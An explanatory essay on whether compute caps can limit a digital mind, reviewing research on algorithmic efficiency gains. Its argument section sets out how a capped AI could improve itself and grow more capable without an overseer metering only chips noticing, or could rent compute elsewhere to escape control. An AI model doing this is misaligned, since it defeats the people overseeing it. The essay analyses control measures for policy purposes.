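# Self-improvement through better algorithms within a fixed compute budget, and whether hardware limits can cap a mind's ability

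## What a compute cap limits and what it leaves free

A compute cap is a legal or technical limit on the computation that a mind running on computers may use. People who worry that such minds could become too powerful have proposed caps as a safeguard. An overseer would restrict the hardware, expecting this to limit the mind's ability. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to monitor than a mind's thoughts. Yet researchers in machine learning, the field that builds artificial intelligence (AI) by training software on data, have repeatedly found ways to reach the same performance with less computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed falls several-fold each year. A mind that benefited from such improvements could become more capable on the same hardware.

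Digital persons are minds that run on computers and that others treat as persons. Some might be AIs, and others might be emulations, which engineers would make by copying the structure of a particular brain into software. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes why their power could grow quickly. Software can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, and with enough hardware a digital mind could think thousands of times faster than a human. Both advantages depend on hardware, so hardware is the natural place to put a limit.

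Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses such limits under the name "stunting". John Danaher's summary of the chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples. It also describes Bostrom's dilemma that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, states the goal more exactly: the AI should be useful but unable to improve itself enough to escape its overseers' control. So a cap that is right at first can be too loose a year later, even if nobody has changed it.

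The dilemma is harder when the capped mind is a person. An emulation slowed to half speed experiences half as much time in each calendar year, so an overseer who wants to treat it decently cannot simply keep tightening the cap.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) worked the proposal out in detail in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They would hold an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the whole range of human mental work, at or below human level by restricting its memory, clock speed, electricity and operations per second. They cite an upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second for the human brain. But they concede that matching this figure might not keep an AGI at human level. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and its processes are not guaranteed to be algorithmically optimal, so an AGI could make better use of the same number of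 operations. They would therefore also forbid self-modification, perhaps by encrypting the AGI's source code, though they admit that such a ban might be very hard to enforce.

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) describes what a mind could do with access to its own code. It could swap an algorithm for one that runs faster or needs less memory. It could design new mental modules for particular kinds of problems, and a module for designing modules would have an especially large effect. It could also try changes on copies of itself and delete the copies that turned out worse. Some improvements would lead to others. For example, better pattern recognition might reveal inefficiencies, and correcting those would free processing time for finding more. Sotala thinks that a mind with such modules might eventually outperform biological minds in any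 domain "even presuming no hardware advantages". Emulations start from a worse position, because people may learn to copy brains before they understand them.

### Four quantities, and two uses of them

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A cap may limit total FLOP, the rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), memory, energy supply, or some combination of these.

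A limit on the rate of computation leaves the total free to grow. A mind held to 10^17 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year and ten times as many in a decade, so it can put as much computation as it likes into any problem that can wait, including improving itself. A mind with a limit on total operations eventually uses them up. If the mind is a person, that amounts to a fixed lifespan, so limiting the rate is more humane. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed limits of both kinds for AI. A limit on energy is looser, because the same number of watts supports more operations when chips become more efficient. A limit on memory restricts how much a mind can store and hold in view at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call anything above 10 Gb unsafe, on the ground that an AGI could then keep something like an offline Wikipedia.

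The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to training compute, which goes into making a model, or running compute, which goes into using it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports the two separately for a range of improvements to finished models that need little or no further training. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute and added nothing to its running compute. Prompting a model to reason step by step took no training compute but made each answer use about ten times as much running compute. Both count as large gains per unit of training compute, but only the second uses more of the budget when running compute is capped.

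An emulation has no training run in this sense, because it inherits what the original brain had learned. Any digital person who keeps learning must divide the same compute budget between learning and thinking.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Capability is how well a mind performs across tasks, however much computation it uses. Algorithmic efficiency is its performance per unit of computation, which rises when the same result takes fewer operations. Davidson and colleagues measure this rise by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old method's computation would have to increase to match a new method's performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat this gain as a function, f(C), of the old method's computation, C, rather than a single number. The new method then needs only C/f(C) to match the old method's performance.

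Suppose an overseer tests the original version of a mind at several compute budgets and plots its scores as a reference curve. This version scores 50 points with 10^15 FLOP per problem, 60 with 10^16, and 70 with 10^17. The overseer sets the cap at 10^16 FLOP per problem. The mind then finds a method that reaches 60 points with 2 × 10^15 FLOP, a fifth of what the original version needed, so f(10^16) is 5.

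It can use this gain in several ways. It can keep scoring 60 and finish each problem in a fifth of the time, or run five equally good copies at once if there is memory for them. It can also use the full 10^16 FLOP on every problem to think better. If f equals 5 at every scale, the new method within the cap performs as well as the old one would with 5 × 10^16 FLOP. Researchers call this figure, the physical computation multiplied by the gain, "effective compute". On the reference curve, it corresponds to about 67 points, because each tenfold increase adds ten points and a fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale.

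These uses match Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, as *Superintelligence 5* summarises them: speed (doing what a human does, only faster), collective (many smaller intellects working together) and quality (doing what humans in practice cannot). A fivefold gain provides five times the speed or five times the copies, but the improvement in thinking depends on the slope of the reference curve and is seven points here.

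The gain can vary with scale. Suppose that f doubles with each tenfold increase in the old method's computation, so that f(10^16) is 5 and f(10^17) is 10. The new method at the cap of 10^16 FLOP then matches the old one at 10^17 FLOP and scores 70. An improvement whose gain grows with computation is called a scale-dependent innovation. An overseer who saw a fivefold saving at 60 points, and assumed the same saving at the full budget, would underestimate what the mind can do with that budget. The published definitions also differ here. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget and ask how many times more computation the old method would need, which gives 10 at the cap, while f(10^16) is 5. The two definitions agree only when f is constant.

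The size of an algorithmic gain also depends on which older method it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential relative to an outdated algorithm even when there is none relative to a current one. For a mind under a compute cap, it is most useful to measure gains against the version its overseer approved.

### Ways to do more with the same operations

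Practice is the most familiar way to do more with the same amount of computation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) uses psychologists' distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation, and notes that people learn to solve by intuition some problems that at first required deliberation. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, produced something like this in language models. Such models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and because every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation to produce, the reasoning accounts for most of the computation used to run them. The researchers made two copies of one model. The teacher copy saw a problem with some or all of the written reasoning, while the student copy saw only the problem and learned to match the teacher's predictions.

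On grade-school mathematics, the smaller of their two models scored 94% when it reasoned at length, using about 2,300 tokens, and 86% when it answered briefly, using about 260. After training to absorb all of the reasoning, it scored about 92% with an eighth of the teacher's tokens. This was roughly the length of its old brief answers, so it gained six points for nearly the same compute per answer. On graph colouring, a puzzle that requires search, a model that had absorbed all its reasoning scored only 12%, against 92% for the teacher and 29% for the student before training. Students that absorbed only part of the reasoning beat the teacher by four or five points with a half to two thirds of its tokens. Training seems to replace the routine part of the reasoning, but the model still has to work some of the problem out. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a similar step for a model with a trillion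 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The developers picked its shortest correct solutions, had the model remove whatever it classed as redundant, and trained the base model on the remainder.

A mind can also write down its habits. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model review its own solutions and compile a handbook of short instructions, such as a reminder to count possibilities digit by digit to avoid counting any twice. Given the relevant entries, models solved mathematics problems with up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens and no loss of accuracy. Reading the entries also takes compute, which the 46% figure doesn't include, but further training can build the instructions into the model so that it no longer has to read them.

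A better procedure can save far more computation than practice does. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that computes the thirtieth number by calling itself for each of the two previous numbers, and so on down, performs 832,039 additions. A program that starts at the beginning and keeps the last two numbers in memory performs 28. For the sixtieth number, the counts are about 1.5 trillion and 58, so the saving grows with the size of the task. Few steps in a mind's thinking can be as wasteful as the first program, but nobody can tell how many are by examining the processor.

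Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy but lets the same hardware process more numbers in the same time. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports on a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in a 4-bit format. Its error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) finds in larger comparisons that some layers must stay at high precision for the model to recover its accuracy. Lower precision lets a mind do more under a cap on chips, energy or memory, but not under a strict cap on FLOP, because a 4-bit multiplication still counts as one operation.

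Sparser computation, by contrast, reduces the number of operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) started with models of this type that used about a tenth of their parameters on each token. They added a large table of stored results, in which the model looks up common short phrases instead of reconstructing their meaning each time. With total parameters and FLOP held equal, the model with a table scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge and 5.0 higher on one of reasoning than the model without it. In another experiment, computation per token stayed fixed while the table grew from about 258,000 entries to 10 million, and the model's error kept falling along a regular curve. Performance suffered when they shifted too much capacity from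 computation to the table, and they concluded that memory cannot replace computation in reasoning that depends on context. Still, the table can be kept in a computer's ordinary memory, away from the AI chips, with a slowdown of under 3%, so a meter on the chips alone would not detect it.

Stored results can also come from thinking ahead. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) had models study a text before any question about it arrived and write down inferences that might be useful. The models then needed about a fifth of the computation at question time for the same accuracy. Much of that computation was moved earlier, since studying the text takes computation too. The paper reports a 2.5-fold fall in average cost with ten questions per text, but it prices a token at question time at ten times one produced in idle hours. A mind that thinks ahead may therefore save nothing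 under a cap on total computation, but under a cap on the rate, it can use idle hours to answer faster later.

### The argument in premises

The case against relying on a cap alone runs as follows.

1. The cap fixes the computation available to the mind.
2. Capability depends on computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
3. Efficiency can rise a great deal while computation stays fixed.
4. The mind can obtain those gains within its budget.
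5. An overseer who meters only hardware does not see them.
6. Therefore the mind can become much more capable under the cap without the overseer noticing.

Premise 1 stipulates that the cap holds, although a real mind might rent computing power elsewhere, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn. Premise 2 is close to a definition for any single test, because effective compute is defined by the reference curve. It becomes an empirical claim when one number has to represent general ability. Davidson and colleagues caution that a fivefold gain on one benchmark need not be worth as much overall as five times the training compute, and the treatment that greatly improved Kalwar's model at arithmetic ruined its performance at graph colouring.

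Premise 3 is an entirely empirical claim about headroom, the factor by which efficiency could still rise on given hardware before the mind reached the best possible program. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s for running an emulation in real time and of 10^11 or 10^14 for an AI free to use any algorithm that works. If these estimates are right, copying a brain takes at least ten thousand times as much compute as doing its work some other way, so a cap high enough for an emulation would be very loose for an AI. But they are guesses by different people about machines that nobody had built, and they show only how uncertain the answer was.

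Premise 4 is also empirical, and it may be the hardest to settle. If the mind has to discover its own improvements, much depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Experiments use the same compute budget as everything else, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale-dependent innovations may look unimpressive in small trials, so a compute limit can hinder their discovery as well as their use. But a mind can also learn of improvements by reading. In Sotala's simplest case, an AGI finds a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it already runs and swaps it in.

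Premise 5 depends partly on what "hardware" covers. A growing lookup table shows up on a meter that includes storage. But if the mind finds a better procedure and uses the freed compute on harder problems, the chips stay exactly as busy as before. To notice the improvement, an overseer would have to test the mind again or check which program is running, for instance by attestation, a cryptographic proof that particular hardware ran a particular program.

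## Evidence from published models

Developers have released thousands of language models since 2012. For many of these models, researchers know or can estimate the training compute, the release date and the score on some common test, so they can compare how much computation a given level of performance took in each year. When later models reach the same score with less computation, researchers can express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain. These studies use models that companies and universities had already released, rather than models trained for the purpose, and this causes much of the uncertainty.

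### The baseline, 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), for which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models. Of these, 231 came with enough information to use. They recorded each model's loss, L, on text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes newspaper articles. The loss is lower when the model predicts the text better, meaning that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next.

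They began with a scaling law, a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to models of a single design:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little text.

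This formula has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues added one by supposing that every year's improvements make each parameter and each token go further. A model from year Y then performs as if it had more of both than it really has:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement. With N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D, the formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training text and its date. The researchers then fitted the constants to the 231 models. They left E out of their preferred version because they could not estimate it precisely from the data.

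The last step combines the two growth rates into one for effective compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add, and the doubling times satisfy 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

The researchers estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3). They tried around 90 versions of the formula. The ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

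Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues call that extrapolation naive. Their data do not show a gain of even 10,000 times, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison. Part of the total may also come from innovations whose benefits depend on scale, which would help less if a mind could not grow. Over the same years, physical compute grew about a million-fold. The researchers attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth and 5 to 40% to better algorithms, so by their estimate most of the improvement came from compute, which a cap restricts.

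### Newer estimates

The baseline stops at the end of a model's main training run, so it excludes the compute used to run the model afterwards. Companies rarely publish that figure, but they publish prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

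Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies accept lower margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They then divided the rate of price decline by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. Before these adjustments, the decline varied greatly with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

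*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher figure for how quickly developers reproduce an existing capability with less training compute. For each capability level on an index that averages ten tests, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in required compute per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each level's reliability gave about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

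The slopes behind these averages range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and one critic objected that a few wasteful models had produced the high ones. The developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. When such a model is the first to reach a given level of performance, the next efficiently trained model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 baseline, gives an extreme case in a review for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would be a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

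Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer the median, which is still several times the older estimate.

Scher's figures also count only training compute, whereas many recent models reason at length before answering, which shifts computation from training to use. In one pair that he checked by hand, Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven and a half months older, with about an eleventh of the training compute. The newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index, but it used only about 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 72 billion for the older model, so it probably took less compute to run as well.

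Ho's February 2026 review compares these studies. They include *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale and gives 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method. For the 2024 baseline, Ho recalculates the interval with updated data as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. His best guess, counting all of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but he doubts that several different approaches would all point to fast progress by coincidence.

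The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four earlier results. Half the weight goes to the price study, whose figure for GPQA Diamond has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The other half is split equally among the 2024 baseline, a study of image recognition, and an estimate limited to improvements that work at every scale, which is only about 9% a year. Tadepalli does not include Scher's figures or the *Rosetta Stone* results, which largely explains why the combined estimate is so far below Ho's guess.

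Writers on policy have chosen different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses 3-fold to 60-fold. The choice matters to anyone who sets a cap. A capped mind's effective compute would reach ten times what its overseer had approved in two and a half years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, in one year at 10-fold, and in less than seven months at 60-fold.

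### Differences between laboratories

In the formula behind the 2024 baseline, the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every laboratory in a given year were equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the resulting error does not average out, because laboratories decide how much to spend on training after seeing how good their methods are.

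If laboratories with better methods also train on more text, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the amount of text and the date, so it attributes too much of the gain to text and underestimates progress over time. If a laboratory with better methods instead stops at a modest amount of text because it is already ahead of its rivals, the formula underestimates the value of text and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of methods and the amount of text produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

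There is some evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent β, which describes how fast loss falls as text increases, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Since the formula for the rate of progress divides by β, the rate could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a 2.7-fold gain each year would shrink to a gain of about 12%. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but Ho concedes in a review that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

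One partial remedy is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers came to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of this period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But their estimate for the middle part is just as large, so by their figures shared progress stopped in about mid-2024.

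The differences between developers were larger than this. The most efficient needed about a sixtieth of the training compute that small developers needed for the same score. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this spread reflects specialisation, and the compute figures for several large models are outsiders' guesses. Still, the spread suggests that a mind running on ordinary methods could gain more by adopting the best existing ones than by waiting a year or two for the field to advance. The separate developer terms do not fully answer Whitfill, since a company can also decide how much compute to spend on each model.

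### What improved at a fixed budget

Nearly all of these figures measure how much less computation it takes to reach an earlier score. How far scores can rise with the same computation matters more for a mind whose compute is capped.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best scores at a given training budget rise over time. They plotted the scores of about 5,000 models on six tests against the compute used to train the base model behind each one. To the models of one period they fitted a curve with 98% of the scores below it, which marks roughly the best score anyone achieved at each budget. They then checked whether models from the next period scored above that curve. On four of the tests, which cover knowledge, science questions and reasoning, few did, and the share of scores below the old curve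 stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

In competition mathematics, newer models kept beating the old curve. A further 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, followed much the same pattern. Even in mathematics, the improvement came mainly with large amounts of training compute, with little sign of it at small amounts. This is good evidence that a cap on training compute would hold back some abilities for a year or two. The evidence is stronger because the researchers did not count the compute that developers used to refine the base models. However, they warn that a new kind of training method could lift the whole curve.

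The gains at fixed training compute are easier to see over a longer period. Ho's review compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that took about the same amount of compute to train. The newer model does far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Ho estimates from this comparison that efficiency rose 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

The results also differ if model size is held fixed instead of training compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A model's size largely determines how much computation each token takes, so a cap on running compute alone would have allowed most of this improvement, as long as the answers did not get much longer. But training also takes compute, and Tadepalli cites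 an estimate that developers can cut running compute tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute for training. A cap on both would make that trade much harder.

*The Price of Progress* also measures how quickly models improved at a fixed running cost. On GPQA Diamond, scores measured this way improved only about half as fast as scores overall. The rest of the progress accompanied higher spending, and the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. In mathematics and software engineering, holding the cost fixed made much less difference.

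*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes, and Hardware* (2026) reports no detectable trend with release date in the energy that open-weight models use per point scored on a set of tests. This was true on all three hardware platforms. When a developer replaced a model with a newer one of the same size, energy per point typically changed by only 3%. These results seem at first to contradict the fall in prices.

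But energy per point understates gains in efficiency, because later points take more energy than earlier ones. On the earlier reference curve, going from 60 to 70 points takes ten times the computation, so the old method would need more than eight times as much computation per point. A new model that scores 70 with no increase in energy per point is therefore much more efficient. The same study found that successors that answered without extended reasoning gained 7.6 points for about the same energy, which is what improvement under a cap would look like. However, successors that reasoned at length lost 1.3 points while using 6% less energy.

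### Better data and larger teachers

Some of the measured progress comes from preparing models for the tests. Developers know which tests the public follows and can train their models on similar questions, which may raise scores more than general ability. Ho thinks this inflates the estimates only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the actual questions from a 2025 mathematics competition had leaked into training data. Models released after the competition did a little better on it than their scores on older problems predicted, but across 90 models the difference could easily have been chance.

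Better training data probably accounts for much more. Beren Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and Ho's review adopts his argument in part. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text, generate more of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on examples and practice tasks that target the skills they want. Millidge points out that Qwen3 has almost the same design as the much weaker Llama 2. Ho makes a similar comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the differences in their design.

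The 2024 baseline cannot distinguish better learning algorithms from better training data. If cleaner text teaches a model more per token, effective data rises in the formula just as it would with a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

Distillation is the training of a smaller model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, so distillation saves compute overall only when people use the student heavily or train many students from one teacher. As Ho notes, it also gives no access to abilities beyond those that someone has already used the compute to create.

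*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that distillation is the main reason running costs fall threefold a year. When the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them improve too. The essay's author admits to having no experience training language models and offers no direct measurement. Ho also points out that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, so distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

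Better data and distillation both use resources from outside the measured model's budget. A mind confined to its own cap cannot train a larger teacher, and any practice material it writes uses up part of the same budget. The published rates therefore overstate what such a mind could achieve alone. They are a better guide for a capped mind that is allowed to read what others produce, because it uses its budget only to read the text, not to produce it.

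The same essay gives a rough idea of how much would be left. Nanochat, a recent small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, some 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. The essay tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms, and 2.5 to a closer fit between software and chips. A mind under a strict cap on FLOP, with no outside data, would keep only the factor of 5 from better algorithms, or about 26% a year. If the cap were on chips instead, it would also keep the factor of 2.5 from the closer fit, for a total of about 43% a year.

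## Evidence from training experiments at fixed compute

Published models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one gets more out of its computation than another. Experimenters avoid this problem by training models themselves, changing one method while keeping the training text and the test the same, and measuring how much computation each version needs. If performance improves at the same budget, extra hardware cannot be the reason, so these experiments are the closest that machine learning comes to testing a mind under a compute cap. Their weakness is that they are small, because university researchers can rarely afford runs nearly as large as those behind commercial models.

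### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 baseline implies for 2012 to 2023. They started with a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, a 2017 design that nearly all current language models use, connects each token directly to every earlier token in the passage. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, retuned the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss on unseen web text.

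Most components made little difference. The largest compute saving, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the signals inside the network before each stage instead of after it. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training, saved a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent. A better way of marking word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) saved a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the total by less than 5%.

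Gundlach and colleagues found that combining such methods saved less compute than earlier work had assumed. That work assumed that savings multiply, so a method that halves the compute and another that cuts it to a third would together cut it to a sixth. But when the researchers put four older components back at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. Similarly, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, which reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times less.

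The researchers explain this by comparing the network to a car. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer fit it. Testing each part alone therefore exaggerates its contribution. For the same reason, multiplying the published gains of known techniques will probably overestimate how much a capped mind can still improve.

The researchers also used other studies' estimates for improvements they could not test well at this size: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

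### Gains that grow with the budget

Some of the missing factor could come from inventions that help large models much more than small ones. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each budget:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid on this text. The exponent α, which describes how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

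The exponents also determine how fast the gap widens. At equal loss, the compute-equivalent gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9, close to the doubling in the earlier invented example.

The improvements made to the Transformer after 2017, by contrast, gave a roughly constant advantage, because an early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. The choice between AdamW and gradient descent also made little difference to the exponent.

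The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing a training budget between model size and text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. The two rules perform similarly at the budgets that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but at larger budgets the older rule wastes more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using published formulas. They assumed that developers had followed the two rules, which is uncertain for many models.

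They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a factor of 352, the new division of the budget 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition so that each factor can have a share. (Some summaries quote larger totals from an earlier version of the paper.)

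At a fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the same inventions may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers expect from hardware in a decade. So the efficiency of the best methods seemed to rise steadily partly because developers increased training compute by about 4.1-fold a year. A mind that adopts the Transformer under a fixed compute cap gets a single jump in efficiency, and the advantage doesn't grow after that because its compute doesn't increase.

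That jump is much larger under a high cap than under a low one. If a mind with outdated methods had a cap of 10^16 FLOP for training, reading about everything invented since 2012 would help it modestly. Under a cap a million times higher, the same reading could make its training thousands of times more efficient. An overseer who raises a cap therefore gives the mind more computation and also increases the value of methods it has not yet adopted.

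Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into those that depend on compute and those that do not. They tested several in small GPT-2-type models of two sizes. Three compute-independent techniques together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. For the Transformer itself, they used published translation results, in which older systems needed 20 to 50 times as much compute to match it. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 77 times at 2017 budgets, which is reasonably close for such different methods.

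One of the three techniques behind the 3.5-fold gain is FlashAttention, which speeds up the same calculation by reorganising how a chip moves data. It does not reduce the number of operations, so, like lower precision, it would not help a mind under a strict cap on FLOP.

Josephson, a member of the same team, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. But the experiments used models of about 165 million parameters, and the team classified many innovations from the literature rather than by training models at several scales. The finding that some gains persist in small models is therefore better supported than the 99% figure.

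### What small runs cannot settle

The total of 3,360 depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, and the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is on the order of 100,000 times larger than the budgets of those runs, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper end is higher than the 22,000 they were trying to explain. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all these variations.

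The LSTM's exponent is the weaker of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Kaplan's rule also shows that this kind of evidence can mislead. The rule came from careful experiments, but it was wrong for large models partly because those experiments used small ones.

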